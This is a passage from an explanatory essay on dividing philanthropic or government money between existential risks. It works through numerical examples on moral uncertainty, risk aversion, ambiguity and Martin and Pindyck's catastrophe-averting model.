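That calculation assumes that happiness has the same value on both views and that suffering is ten times worse on the suffering-focused one. But neither view determines which scale is right. Suffering could instead be equally bad on both views, with happiness a tenth as good on the suffering-focused one. The suffering-focused losses would then be 19.5 and 5.5, the blended rate would fall to 0.70, and the whole budget would go to B.

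*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes this as one of two main problems with the approach. One proposed solution puts all views on an equal footing, for example by scoring each view's best option 1 and its worst 0. Here B then scores 0.6 and A scores 0.4, so B gets everything, and the size of the stakes no longer matters.

The other problem is fanaticism, where a view with enormous stakes dominates the decision even if the funder thinks it is very unlikely to be right. Suppose the funder has 99% credence in the view that counts all future lives and 1% in a view on which the regime is a loss of 10,000 units and extinction is no loss. The expected loss is then 159 from the regime and 99 from extinction, so giving the second view even 1% credence moves the whole budget from B to A.

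### A share for each view

A funder could instead give each view a share of the money to spend by its own standards. With shares equal to credences, $60 million goes to B and $40 million to A, which removes 0.48 points from B and 0.4 from A. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor with the same credences in two theories, one favoring global health and the other future generations, and treats a 60–40 split as plausible at first sight. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant write in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, although no earlier theory of moral uncertainty supports it.

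The best-known defence of dividing money between moral outlooks is *Worldview Diversification* (2016) by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky uses "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs, about morality, facts or methods, that favors a certain kind of giving. He recommends putting significant resources behind each highly plausible worldview, though not necessarily equal amounts.

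His first argument relies on diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of them is five times as good a use of money as each of the others, and giving any worldview ten times as much money achieves only twice as much good. Putting all the money into the best one achieves 10 units of good (5 × 2), while dividing it equally achieves 14 (5 + 9). This is the rule of equal marginal returns again, and it needs some common measure of good. The argument also fails if one worldview is far better than the rest. If the best one is a hundred times as good as each of the others, putting all the money into it achieves 200 units, while dividing it equally achieves 109.

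Karnofsky's second argument doesn't depend on a common measure. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich might agree that whoever gets the money will fund everyone's favorite causes up to the point of diminishing returns. On the figures above, the rich person's own cause would lose nine tenths of the money but only half of the results, and each of the other causes would gain a great deal. But under constant returns, they would gain nothing on average from the agreement, because a guaranteed tenth of the money achieves as much as a one-in-ten chance of all of it.

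Karnofsky also mentions benefits such as having expert staff ready if the funder's views change. He doesn't think the approach makes sense for someone giving $100,000 a year, or for someone confident that one cause is far better than the others. One of his worldviews favors reducing global catastrophic risks as a whole, while others favor helping farm animals or the global poor. Giving each worldview a share of the money determines how much goes to existential risk, but it doesn't divide that amount between war and pandemics unless the worldviews differ on those too.

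### Bargaining between views

The views could also negotiate over the budget. Bostrom (2009) sketched a moral parliament, in which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to the funder's credence in it. Newberry and Ord develop this idea. The delegates bargain as if a lottery will settle the matter, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote, so even a large majority has reason to offer the minority something. The option with the most votes then wins, which avoids the risk of the lottery picking something almost nobody wanted. (The delegates are imaginary, so they never find out.)

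With constant returns, a 60–40 split is worth the same to each side as a lottery with a 60% chance of spending everything on B and a 40% chance of spending it on A, so neither side gains by agreeing to the split. If they don't compromise, the 60 delegates outvote the 40, and B gets everything. With square-root returns, one side would vote to give A 36% and the other 95%. Both prefer a compromise giving A about 60% to the lottery, so they have reason to split the budget.

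The mathematician John Nash developed a more exact method in bargaining theory. It measures how much each side would gain compared with what would happen if the talks failed, then picks the option with the largest product of gains. Raising each gain to the power of the credence in that side's view gives more likely views more influence. Changing the scale on which one view measures value multiplies every option's product by the same amount, so the method doesn't need a common scale.

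In the example, A gets the whole budget if no money is spent when the talks fail. Moving the money from B to A reduces the all-lives view's gain by a quarter but more than quadruples the suffering-focused view's gain. The result changes if each view would otherwise spend its own share, as in the version that *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores. Any move away from 60–40 would then leave one side worse off, so the budget stays split 60–40.

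| Method, with constant returns | A's share |
|---|---|
| Expected moral value, if the views agree about happiness | 100% |
| Expected moral value, if the views agree about suffering | 0% |
| Shares equal to credences | 40% |
| Parliament that reaches no compromise | 0% |
| Nash bargaining, if no money is spent when talks fail | 100% |
| Nash bargaining, if each view spends its own share when talks fail | 40% |

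Bargaining avoids the need for a common scale, but it requires a decision about what happens if bargaining fails, which matters just as much. Philosophers disagree about whether this is progress. In a 2019 draft, Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt found bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism, but tentatively preferred expected moral value. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question whether bargaining is better than a version of expected moral value that sets the scale from the structure of each theory.

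Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament is better at finding compromises. Suppose that spending the $100 million on international cooperation would lower A by 0.5 points and B by 0.44. This would be better than the 60–40 split on both views, though not the best option on either. A funder who maximises expected moral value would choose it only if the blended rate fell between 0.72 and 0.88. Rejecting the compromise outside that range is a fault if the funder thinks each plausible view deserves a say, but a funder trying to do the most good in expectation has no reason to prefer a compromise as such.

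### How fixed shares waste money

Dividing the money in the same proportions every year can leave every view worse off than a trade would, as *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) shows. Suppose the funder has $100 million in each of two years. In the first year, the whole sum could reduce A by 1.0 point or B by 0.8. In the second, peace work has stalled and vaccines have improved, so the same sum could reduce A by 0.5 points or B by 1.6. The suffering-focused view could borrow $20 million from the other view in the first year and repay it in the second.

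| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total off A | Total off B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | $40 million on A, $60 million on B | $40 million on A, $60 million on B | 0.60 points | 1.44 points |
| With the loan | $60 million on A, $40 million on B | $20 million on A, $80 million on B | 0.70 points | 1.60 points |

Each risk receives the same total funding as before, but both fall further. The fixed shares imply contradictory exchange rates. The funder treats a one-point reduction in B as worth at least 1.25 points off A when it refuses to move money from B to A in the first year, but as worth at most 0.31 points off A when it refuses to move money from A to B in the second.

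Sempere regards trading between worldviews as a patch, because the resulting rate depends on bargaining skill and stubbornness. He would rather estimate how much progress in each area is worth and apply the same values every year, though he admits that these estimates are still very rudimentary for work on the long-term future. The flaw also has a simpler cause, which is giving each risk a fixed budget every year. A funder with only one moral view would waste money in the same way by doing this, and could avoid it by letting money move between years.

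### When neither outcome is better

So far, each view has had an exact exchange rate. But even within a single view, some outcomes may be impossible to rank. Two outcomes are incomparable if neither is better and they aren't equally good.

The small-improvement test helps distinguish outcomes that cannot be ranked from outcomes that are equal in value. Suppose someone carefully compares extinction with a permanent dystopia in which people still fall in love and raise children but are never free, and judges that neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, giving everyone in the dystopia one extra holiday a year would have to make it better than extinction. Most people who couldn't rank the original pair would still not judge the improved dystopia better than extinction. If they are right, extinction and the original dystopia are not equal.

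A sceptic can reply that these people just don't know which outcome is better. If they were very unsure, one extra holiday wouldn't settle the question, even if it had an exact answer. The test therefore shows incomparability only if the person is confident that the improved dystopia is not better, rather than merely not confident that it is. That condition is hard to meet for outcomes this remote. But incomparability is still hard to set aside. Newberry and Ord note that, on one understanding of expected moral value, even a tiny credence in a theory with many incomparable options makes every option incomparable.

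Even if two outcomes cannot be ranked, some reductions in their risks may still be comparable. Taking five points off the risk of the dystopia seems clearly better than taking a millionth of a point off the risk of extinction. It is more plausible that the exchange rate has a range. For example, a point off A might be worth between a quarter of a point and four points off B, with no exact figure in that range being correct. One budget is then better than another only if it is better at every rate in the range.

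In the running example, A is the better use of the money at rates above 0.8 and B at rates below it, so neither is better overall. This would remain true if the $100 million took anything from 0.2 to 3.2 points off A. Below that range B should get the whole budget, and above it A should. A small difference in cost therefore doesn't settle which risk to fund, but a large one can.

### Whether the funder has to split

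If returns are constant, incomparability doesn't require splitting the money to respect both values. An even split takes 0.5 points off A and 0.4 off B. Spending everything on A would take another 0.5 points off A but nothing off B, and the range doesn't determine whether that is better. The same is true of any two ways of dividing the money, so all of them are permitted, including spending everything on either risk.

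If returns instead grow with the square root of spending, the best share for A is 9% at the lowest rate in the range and 96% at the highest. Giving A everything is then a mistake, because a 96% share is better at every rate in the range. Diminishing returns are therefore the reason the funder must split the budget, while incomparability only leaves the funder free to choose any share for A between 9% and 96%.

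If the funder has no exchange rate at all between the two risks, the only remaining rule is to avoid budgets that do worse against one risk and no better against the other. This rule relies on Strong Pareto, the principle that an option is better overall if it is at least as good in every respect and better in some. Hedden and Muñoz (2023) defend this principle against recent counterexamples.

The freedom to choose is risky for someone who makes more than one decision. In the two-year example, a funder with the range from a quarter to four could spend everything on B in the first year, removing 0.8 points, and everything on A in the second, removing 0.5. Each choice is permitted on its own, but the opposite order would have removed 1.0 point from A and 1.6 from B, which is better by every standard.

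A funder can avoid this by planning both years together, but only if it can foresee what the second year will offer. Newberry and Ord find a similar dilemma for moral parliaments. A parliament that decides one question at a time can choose a sequence of options that every theory considers worse than another sequence, but deciding everything at once is impossibly complex.

The funder can more easily pick one rate from the range and keep to it. At a rate of one for one, the funder would choose A in the first year and B in the second without predicting anything. Any other fixed rate would also prevent a sequence that is worse by every standard, because the funder would always maximise the same weighted sum of the two reductions. The chosen rate need not be correct, since there may be no correct rate. But two foundations that choose different rates could waste money between them if one funds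 B in the first year and the other funds A in the second.

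## Whether caution is a reason to spread

Investors spread their money over many companies to limit their losses, and a cautious funder might want to treat existential risks the same way. Suppose each of 100 companies is equally likely to turn an investment into 2.2 times as much or into nothing, independently of the others. Someone who puts $100 into one company will have $110 on average, but has a 50% chance of losing everything. Someone who puts $1 into each will also have $110 on average, and has a 99% chance of ending up with between $80 and $140.

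Spreading works for the investor because the investor cares only about the total return, so a company that does well makes up for one that fails. Humanity's survival is different. If a world war destroys humanity's prospects, a successful programme against pandemics does nothing to make up for it.

### Survival or catastrophe

Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't. Every way of dividing the budget is then a gamble between the same two outcomes, and the funder can only change how likely survival is.

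Economists usually describe risk aversion with a utility function in which each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. A person with such a function prefers a sure 50 to an even chance of 100 or nothing. But if S is the chance of survival, the expected utility of a budget is

u(0) + S × (u(100) − u(0)),

which rises with S however the function curves. Even someone extremely averse to risk would choose the budget with the highest chance of survival.

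Buchak has developed an alternative to expected utility theory that allows for another kind of caution. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains it with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who enjoys every new species as much as the last. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Expected utility theory favors the gamble because it offers 50 on average, but Pettigrew thinks it rational for her to choose the sure 49.

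In Buchak's theory, the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as on its probability. Take three outcomes with utilities u_1, u_2 and u_3, from worst to best, and probabilities p_1, p_2 and p_3. The value of the gamble is

u_1 + R(p_2 + p_3) × (u_2 − u_1) + R(p_3) × (u_3 − u_2).

The person is sure of getting at least u_1. Each further gain is weighted by R(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that much and R is the person's "risk function". If R(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. For a cautious person, R(p) might be p². An even chance of 100 birds then counts as only 25, so Sheila takes the sure 49.

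With only survival and catastrophe, the formula shrinks to 100 × R(S). Since R always rises with the probability, a higher chance of survival is better at every level of caution. In the running example, where $100 million would take 1.0 point off the war (risk A) or 0.8 points off the pandemic (risk B), the ranking stays the same:

| Use of the $100 million | Chance of surviving both | Value if R(p) = p | Value if R(p) = p² |
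|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 89.18% | 89.2 | 79.5 |
| Half on each | 89.05% | 89.1 | 79.3 |
| All on B | 88.92% | 88.9 | 79.1 |

Backing many projects instead of one makes the result more predictable, but does not in itself make survival more likely, even when nobody knows whether any given programme works. Suppose a large peace programme has an even chance of taking two points off A or none. A funder could instead back 20 smaller programmes, each with an even and independent chance of taking off 0.1 points or none. The total removed would be much more predictable, but it would still average one point, so humanity's chance of survival would be the same. The same reasoning applies to a project that might backfire. One with an 80% chance of removing 1.5 points and a 20% chance of adding one point also removes one point on average, so it is just as good for someone who cares only about survival.

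### More than two outcomes

Caution starts to matter when some outcomes are worse than extinction, or when catastrophes differ in how much survives them. In Pettigrew's main example, a long happy future is worth 10¹⁹ units and has a 1 in 100,000 chance, while a long miserable future is worth −10¹⁹ and has a 1 in 10 million chance. Extinction has a 1 in 100 chance, and a middling future has the remaining probability. Preventing extinction raises the probability of every other future in proportion, so it adds a hundred times as much probability to the happy future as to the miserable one. Prevention therefore clearly increases expected utility.

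If R(p) = p^1.5, the agent is roughly as cautious as someone who values 35 birds for sure as much as an even chance of 100 or none. This agent weighs the happy future as if its chance were 1 in 32 million, and the miserable one as if its chance were 1 in 7 million. Pettigrew concludes that this moderately cautious agent should prefer to hasten extinction. He expects many people to take this as a reason to reject the moral assumptions behind the example, but stays neutral himself. The result is also sensitive to the chance assigned to the miserable future. If that chance were 1 in 40 million, the same agent would want to prevent extinction, and nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of four.

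Someone who isn't cautious might still have to act cautiously for the sake of others. Pettigrew imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous slope. They all care equally about reaching the summit and avoiding injury, but three are cautious enough to prefer going down. He thinks the leader should turn back, because anyone making a choice that could seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Snowden disagrees and rejects risk aversion in choices made for others.

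Their disagreement affects which risk should get the money, but it gives no reason to divide the money. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the war would end in a regime worth 40 and the pandemic in extinction worth nothing, and that the two never happen together. In expected value, cutting the risk of war by one percentage point is then worth as much as cutting the risk of the pandemic by 0.60 points. With R(p) = p², the figure is about 0.57, because the cautious funder is more concerned about the worst outcome. For that funder, spending everything on the pandemic scores 86.36, an even split 86.15, and spending everything on the war 85.94.

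The split is not the better option, because R gets steeper as the probability of a good future rises. Raising that probability from 88% to 89% counts for slightly more than raising it from 87% to 88%. A cautious funder who has started on one risk therefore has, if anything, a little more reason to continue with it. This holds for any number of outcomes if returns are constant and the money changes only how likely the outcomes are.

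Caution can favor splitting when money changes how good each outcome is, as in Buchak's earlier example of two charities that may or may not be effective. If both are equally likely to be effective and the rest of the world is the same either way, a cautious donor will prefer to split $200 between them, unless the charities succeed and fail in exactly the same circumstances. The donor may even accept slightly less good on average in order to split. But if one charity does most of its good when the world is going badly, it serves as insurance, and the cautious donor may give it all $200.

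Most work on existential risk is closer to insurance. Buchak compares three programmes in a world that will probably be worth 0, but might be worth −100 or 100. The first adds about one unit in the ordinary case, the second lowers the chance of −100 by one percentage point, and the third raises the chance of 100 by one point. All three add one unit on average. A cautious person ranks the programme that makes disaster less likely highest and the one that makes the best outcome more likely lowest. Caution about how the world turns out can therefore justify spending more on preventing catastrophes, at least if survival doesn't lead to something worse.

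### The wish to have made a difference

Many people who spread their giving worry more about whether their own money achieves anything than about how the world turns out. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, call this difference-making risk aversion. Their example is Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give to a charity that distributes bed nets or to one that treats parasitic worms. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run. If he gives to both, the chance that his money does no good could fall to 25%.

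Greaves and colleagues argue that this preference conflicts with benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better. They illustrate the conflict with a coin toss. The next table gives the value of the world for each choice, with one of their numbers filled in for simplicity.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Steady project | 20 | 10 |
| Uneven project | 10 | 21 |

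The steady project leads to a world worth 20 or 10, and the uneven project to a world worth 21 or 10, with equal chances in each case. The uneven project is therefore better for the world. But the steady project always makes a difference of 10, while the uneven one makes a difference of either 0 or 21. A donor who is averse enough to making no difference will choose the steady project, which is a worse gamble for everyone else. If the donor's satisfaction grew with the square root of the difference made, they would choose the steady project even if the uneven one made a difference of either 0 or 39.

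When several donors have this attitude, their choices can also guarantee a worse outcome. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed, so if both donors choose the risky option, they save four lives and do no harm. But if each wants to be fairly sure of saving someone, both choose the safe project, and they save the same number of lives while also doing harm. The donors could avoid this by caring about the difference they make together, but Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should stop at two people. If it included everyone, the donors would be back to caring about the world as a whole.

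The coin-toss problem arises because the donor compares each project with doing nothing, separately for heads and for tails. *Better difference-making views* suggests some repairs. One is to compare each project's worst outcome with the worst outcome of doing nothing, and its best with the best. Doing nothing gives 0 or 10. The steady project improves both outcomes by 10, while the uneven one improves the worst by 10 and the best by 11. The donor then prefers the uneven project, as a benevolent person would. Another repair is to stop treating inaction as the only baseline. Most versions of this have the drawback that the choice between two projects can depend on whether a third is available.

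A donor might instead admit to wanting something other than the best world, such as a more meaningful life. Greaves and colleagues accept that this could explain the preference, and they don't claim that every departure from benevolence is wrong. But they find it incoherent for people who seek meaning through benevolence to act against it so they can feel that they made a difference. This objection seems right for a foundation whose stated purpose is to reduce existential risk, but it is weaker against someone who openly wants to help a particular group of people and see the results.

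Even if a funder keeps this preference, it gives little reason to divide money among existential risks. In the running example, the funder makes a difference only if humanity keeps a future it would otherwise have lost. The chance of this is 0.98% if all the money goes to A, 0.85% if the funder splits it evenly, and 0.72% if it all goes to B. A funder who badly wants to have saved the world should therefore still give everything to A.

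Mustafa's case is different. If he halves his gift to a charity, he halves the good it might do, but the chance that it does some good stays the same. Halving the money spent on A halves the chance of success, but success would still save the whole future. Splitting the money between two risks therefore gives two half-sized chances of saving the world, which are no safer than one full-sized chance.

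Caution does become a reason to spread if the funder wants to be confident of having lowered a risk, whether or not the catastrophe would otherwise have happened. Suppose spending the $100 million on A has a 50% chance of lowering that risk by 2.0 points, and spending it on B has a 50% chance of lowering that risk by 1.6 points. Each programme otherwise achieves nothing, and the two succeed independently. Splitting the money equally cuts the chance of removing nothing from 50% to 25%. If the funder's satisfaction grows with the square root of the points removed, the split scores 0.81 and spending everything on A scores 0.71. But the split removes only 0.9 points on average instead of 1.0, so humanity is less likely to survive.

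Projects that could cause a catastrophe are especially unattractive to someone with this attitude. With R(p) = p², a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe counts as only 0.01%, while a 0.01% chance of causing one counts as about 0.02%. This funder would therefore turn down a project that was a hundred times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one. The funder has a reason to move the whole budget to a safer project, or out of existential risk altogether, but not to spread it across several dangerous projects.

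### When the probabilities themselves are in doubt

The analysis so far assumes that the funder can say how likely each outcome is. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which probabilities are right. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever color they have to bet on. This is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory, because it would mean they think red and black each have less than a 50% chance of being drawn from the unknown urn, when the two chances must add up to 100%.

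A funder choosing between existential risks is in the position of someone facing the unknown urn. Suppose experts offer two models of what the $100 million would do:

| | All on A | All on B | 43% on A, 57% on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy model | 1.0 points | 0.2 points | 0.54 points |
| Vaccine model | 0.2 points | 0.8 points | 0.54 points |
| Worst case | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 0.54 points |
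| Average, with equal credence | 0.6 points | 0.5 points | 0.54 points |

If a share s goes to A, the total reduction is 0.2 + 0.8s points under the diplomacy model and 0.8 − 0.6s under the vaccine model. A funder who wants the best worst case should set these equal, which gives s = 0.6/1.4, or 43%. The reduction is then 0.54 points whichever model is right. A funder who gives the models equal credence and wants the largest expected reduction should spend everything on A, for an expected 0.6 points. Guaranteeing the best worst case therefore lowers the expected reduction by about 0.06 points.

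Here caution favors a split even with constant returns, but only if the caution is strong. A milder rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. Under that rule, everything in this example still goes to A until the worst case gets more than 57% of the weight, and then A's share drops straight to 43%.

The split also depends on the models being opposites. Buchak points out that mixing two gambles reduces ambiguity only if their probabilities constrain each other, so that one programme must be good if the other is bad. If both programmes could be ineffective at once, the worst case would be 0.2 points for every split, so spreading would offer no protection.

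The argument for taking ambiguity into account is that experts often have no basis for a single number, and a funder who averages their models acts as if there were one. Buchak treats aversion to ambiguity as reasonable and notes that it is common, so donors who go by their own attitude, or by the attitudes of the people their gift will affect, will often be averse to ambiguity. Buchak leaves open whose attitude should count, and whether donors should consider their own gifts or everyone's giving together.

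Caution about the joint result of all funding can lead each funder to specialise rather than spread. Suppose one funder has already committed $100 million to A, and a second has $100 million to give. A worst-case rule for the combined $200 million would put about $86 million into A. A already has more than that, so the second funder should give everything to B.

Greaves and colleagues raise an objection like the one about Rio and Renzo. Two people each choose an urn, and one bets on drawing a black ball while the other bets on red. A win saves ten lives with the known urn and slightly more with the unknown urn. If both choose the unknown urn, exactly one of them wins, so they are certain to save more lives than if both choose the known urn. But if each dislikes ambiguity about their own contribution, both may choose the known urn.

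This objection doesn't apply to someone who dislikes ambiguity about the world as a whole, but such a person will often have no reason to split. Greaves and colleagues imagine Catalina, who can improve her country's policies after an election if she has made friends with the winning party. Befriending both would make her own influence more predictable, but to make the country's prospects more predictable, she should concentrate on the party that would otherwise govern worse, since her help matters most if that party wins.

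The same thing happens with A and B if the models differ in how dangerous the world is. Suppose the pandemic risk is 20% in the vaccine model but still 2% in the diplomacy model. Total risk is then higher in the vaccine model whatever the funder does, so a funder concerned with the world's worst case should give B everything. With these returns, a split is best only if the vaccine model's total risk is between 0.8 percentage points below and 0.6 points above the diplomacy model's. Published estimates of existential risk differ by far more than that.

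The worst-case rule also gives too much influence to unlikely models. In a third model, for example, the whole budget might take only 0.1 points off A or 0.3 off B. If this model is added and B's risk stays at the original 2% in every model, the rule cuts A's share of the money from 43% to 10%, even if almost nobody believes the new model. A funder could exclude models that are too improbable, but would then need some idea of how probable each one is, and could use that to average across the models instead.

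### A comparison of causes under different attitudes to risk

Laura Duffy's Rethink Priorities report *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* tests how much these attitudes change the ranking of real and hypothetical projects. It compares work on global health, farm animals and existential risk. It includes two kinds of existential risk project, one of which achieves more on average but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire than the other.

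The next table shows some of the results as risk-weighted units of good per $1,000, rounded towards zero to a power of ten. The units differ between columns, so only comparisons within a column mean much. The effects of both existential risk projects in it last between 10,000 and 100,000 years.

| Project | Neutral about risk | Averse to the worst outcomes | Averse to making no difference or doing harm | Strongly averse to ambiguity about the difference made |
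|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, riskier project | 100,000 | 10,000 | −100,000 | −100,000 |
| Existential risk, safer project | 10,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 | 10,000 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Malaria nets | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A funder who is cautious about the state of the world still finds existential risk work highly valuable. If the funder is instead cautious about making a difference, a small amount of caution rules out only the riskier project, while a moderate amount makes both projects worse than doing nothing. For example, someone might give up a certain rescue of 10 people for a chance to save 1,000 only if that chance were at least 3%, even though a 1% chance would save as many people on average. According to one of the report's models, this person should not fund any of the existential risk projects.

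A companion report by Rethink Priorities shows how much the chance of backfiring matters. It models twelve hypothetical projects that each spend $100 million on existential risk, and counts only benefits over the next 120 to 180 years. Two of them reduce risk by almost the same amount on average, about 1.6 and 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, and both have a 90% chance of affecting the risk. If the first project affects the risk, it has a 90% chance of reducing it. The second has only a 55% chance, but removes about twice as much risk when it succeeds. For someone slightly averse to making no difference or doing harm, the second project is worse than doing nothing, while the first can still be worthwhile.

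These results could matter for choosing between A and B if, for example, a peace programme might provoke the war it was meant to prevent. But many of the inputs are guesses, and the existential risk projects don't correspond to particular dangers such as wars or pandemics. Rethink Priorities also leaves out diminishing returns and repeated donations, and it scores each project on its own, so a low score for one project isn't evidence that a mixture would score higher. Testing that would require modelling the projects together, including whether they tend to fail in the same circumstances.

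## Risk reduction large enough to make a society poorer

Most of the calculations so far were about how to divide a fixed budget. A government also has to choose how much to spend in total, and its citizens pay for every programme by consuming less. If the programmes are large enough, this lost consumption can change how many of them are worth having.

The marginal utility of consumption is the benefit a person gets from consuming a little more. It falls as people get richer. Economists often write the utility of consuming C as

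u(C) = C^(1 − η) ÷ (1 − η),

where a higher η (eta) means that marginal utility falls faster. When η is 2, utility is −1/C and marginal utility is 1/C², so halving a person's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them. (Utility is negative on this scale, but only comparisons matter.)

A society's willingness to pay to avert a catastrophe is the largest share of its consumption that it would permanently give up to eliminate the danger. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends averting a catastrophe if this share is larger than the share that averting it would cost. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this test can give the wrong answer when a society faces several large catastrophes and applies it to each separately.

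### Two catastrophes that each halve consumption

In their simplest example, a society consumes 1 unit today and would consume 1 unit later if not for two catastrophes. Each is certain to strike in between unless society averts it, and each halves consumption. If society averts neither, later consumption is 0.25. With η at 2 and no discounting of the future, welfare is then −(1 + 4) = −5.

Suppose society gives up a share w of its consumption in both periods to avert one of the catastrophes. Welfare is then −(1 + 2)/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 40%. If it averts both, welfare is −2/(1 − w), which equals −5 when w is 60%. Society would therefore give up 40% to avert either catastrophe alone, but only 60% to avert both.

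Suppose averting each catastrophe costs 35% of the remaining consumption. Averting each one passes the cost-benefit test, because 40% is more than 35%.

| What society averts | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Averting exactly one catastrophe is best, though averting both is better than averting neither. Paying to avert one lowers welfare today by 0.54 units and raises later welfare by 0.92. Paying to avert the other as well lowers welfare today by a further 0.83 units and raises later welfare by only 0.71 more.

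The further payment hurts more because people are already poorer, and it gains less because the future is already better. Martin and Pindyck use the term "background risk" for the other dangers a society faces while it considers averting one. If there were only one possible catastrophe, society would give up 33% to avert it. The prospect of another raises this to 40%, because people who have suffered one disaster will have more need of whatever society can save from the other. They will also have less left to lose, which reduces the amount society would give up, but this effect is weaker whenever η is above 1. When η is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and the ordinary test works for each catastrophe separately.

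Even if one of the catastrophes disappeared at no cost, society should still refuse to pay 35% to avert the other, because with less background risk it would be willing to pay only 33%.

The example also makes averting both risks less expensive by setting the price of each project as a share of the consumption that is left. If each project instead took 35% of the original consumption, averting both would leave 0.30 units in each period, and welfare would be −6.67, which is worse than doing nothing.

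### Benefits add and costs multiply

In the full model of Martin and Pindyck, several types of catastrophe strike at random and can recur, and each strike permanently cuts consumption by some fraction. Let w be society's willingness to pay to eliminate one type, and let τ (tau) be the cost of doing so, as a permanent tax on consumption. Converted into utility, the benefit and the cost are

B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1.

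The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + K)s).

The benefits in this formula simply add up. Measured in units of B, they are perfectly fungible, since a unit from preventing pandemics is worth as much as a unit from preventing climate disasters, whatever else society averts. If the total tax were fixed, a government would just buy the largest sum of Bs that the tax could pay for. The difficulty comes from choosing the tax as well, because costs multiply. It follows from the formula that a further catastrophe is worth averting only if

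B/K > 1 + the sum of the Bs already secured.

With nothing else averted, B only has to exceed K. Every success then raises the hurdle for the next project.

This can mean leaving the worst catastrophe unaverted. Suppose η is 2 and society would give up 50% of its consumption to avert one large catastrophe, while averting it would cost 33%. Society would also give up 37.5% to avert either of two smaller catastrophes, and averting each would cost 20%. The large catastrophe then has a B of 1 and a K of 0.5, and each smaller one has a B of 0.6 and a K of 0.25.

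| What society averts | Value of the formula |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 |
| One smaller catastrophe | 1.28 |
| The large catastrophe | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The large catastrophe and one smaller one | 1.39 |
| Both smaller catastrophes | 1.41 |

The best choice is to avert both smaller catastrophes and accept the large one. Averting both costs 36% of consumption, only slightly more than averting the large one alone, and brings 1.2 units of benefit instead of 1. If society could avert only one, though, it should choose the large one. A planner who started there and then looked for the best addition would also avert one of the smaller ones and stop at 1.39, short of the best result.

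Many small projects can have the same effect as a few large ones. Suppose society faces many minor catastrophes, and averting each one is worth 2% of consumption but costs 1.5%. If η is 2, society should avert 17 of them, which takes 23% of its consumption, but if η is 4, it should avert only 6.

Most programmes reduce a danger without eliminating it. In this model, making a catastrophe a fraction p less frequent brings exactly p × B of benefit. A society that would give up 50% of its consumption to eliminate a danger would therefore give up 33% to halve its frequency, which is more than half as much. Martin and Pindyck consider two kinds of cost:

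- If reducing a danger in several steps costs the same as doing it all at once, society should eliminate some dangers and ignore others. Barring exact ties, it should partly reduce at most one.
- If the cost climbs steeply as a danger approaches zero, society should partly reduce all of them, following the rule of equal marginal returns.

In both cases the hurdle still rises with the total benefit already secured, but allowing partial reduction makes the results less strange. In one of their examples, if η is 2, averting the first catastrophe is worth 89% of consumption and costs 29%, while averting the second is worth 97% and costs 80%. If society must either avert a catastrophe completely or do nothing about it, it should avert only the second. If it can reduce a risk partially, it should avert the first completely and make the second 37% less frequent.

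### An application to seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven dangers, using figures they describe as rough. The figures for floods, storms and earthquakes come from a large set of past disasters, but the others are largely judgements. For example, they knew of no estimate of the cost of being safe from pandemics, so they assumed 2% of consumption.

| Catastrophe | Cost | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Avert it? | Willingness to pay, η = 4 | Avert it? |
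|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly virus | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

All seven catastrophes pass the ordinary test at both values of η, but society should avert only five of them at one value and four at the other. Climate and bioterrorism swap places between the two sets because a higher η gives more weight to rare, severe losses. The assumed climate catastrophe has a 0.4% chance of happening each year and would cut consumption by 20% on average, while a bioterrorist attack is ten times as likely but would cut it by only 3%.

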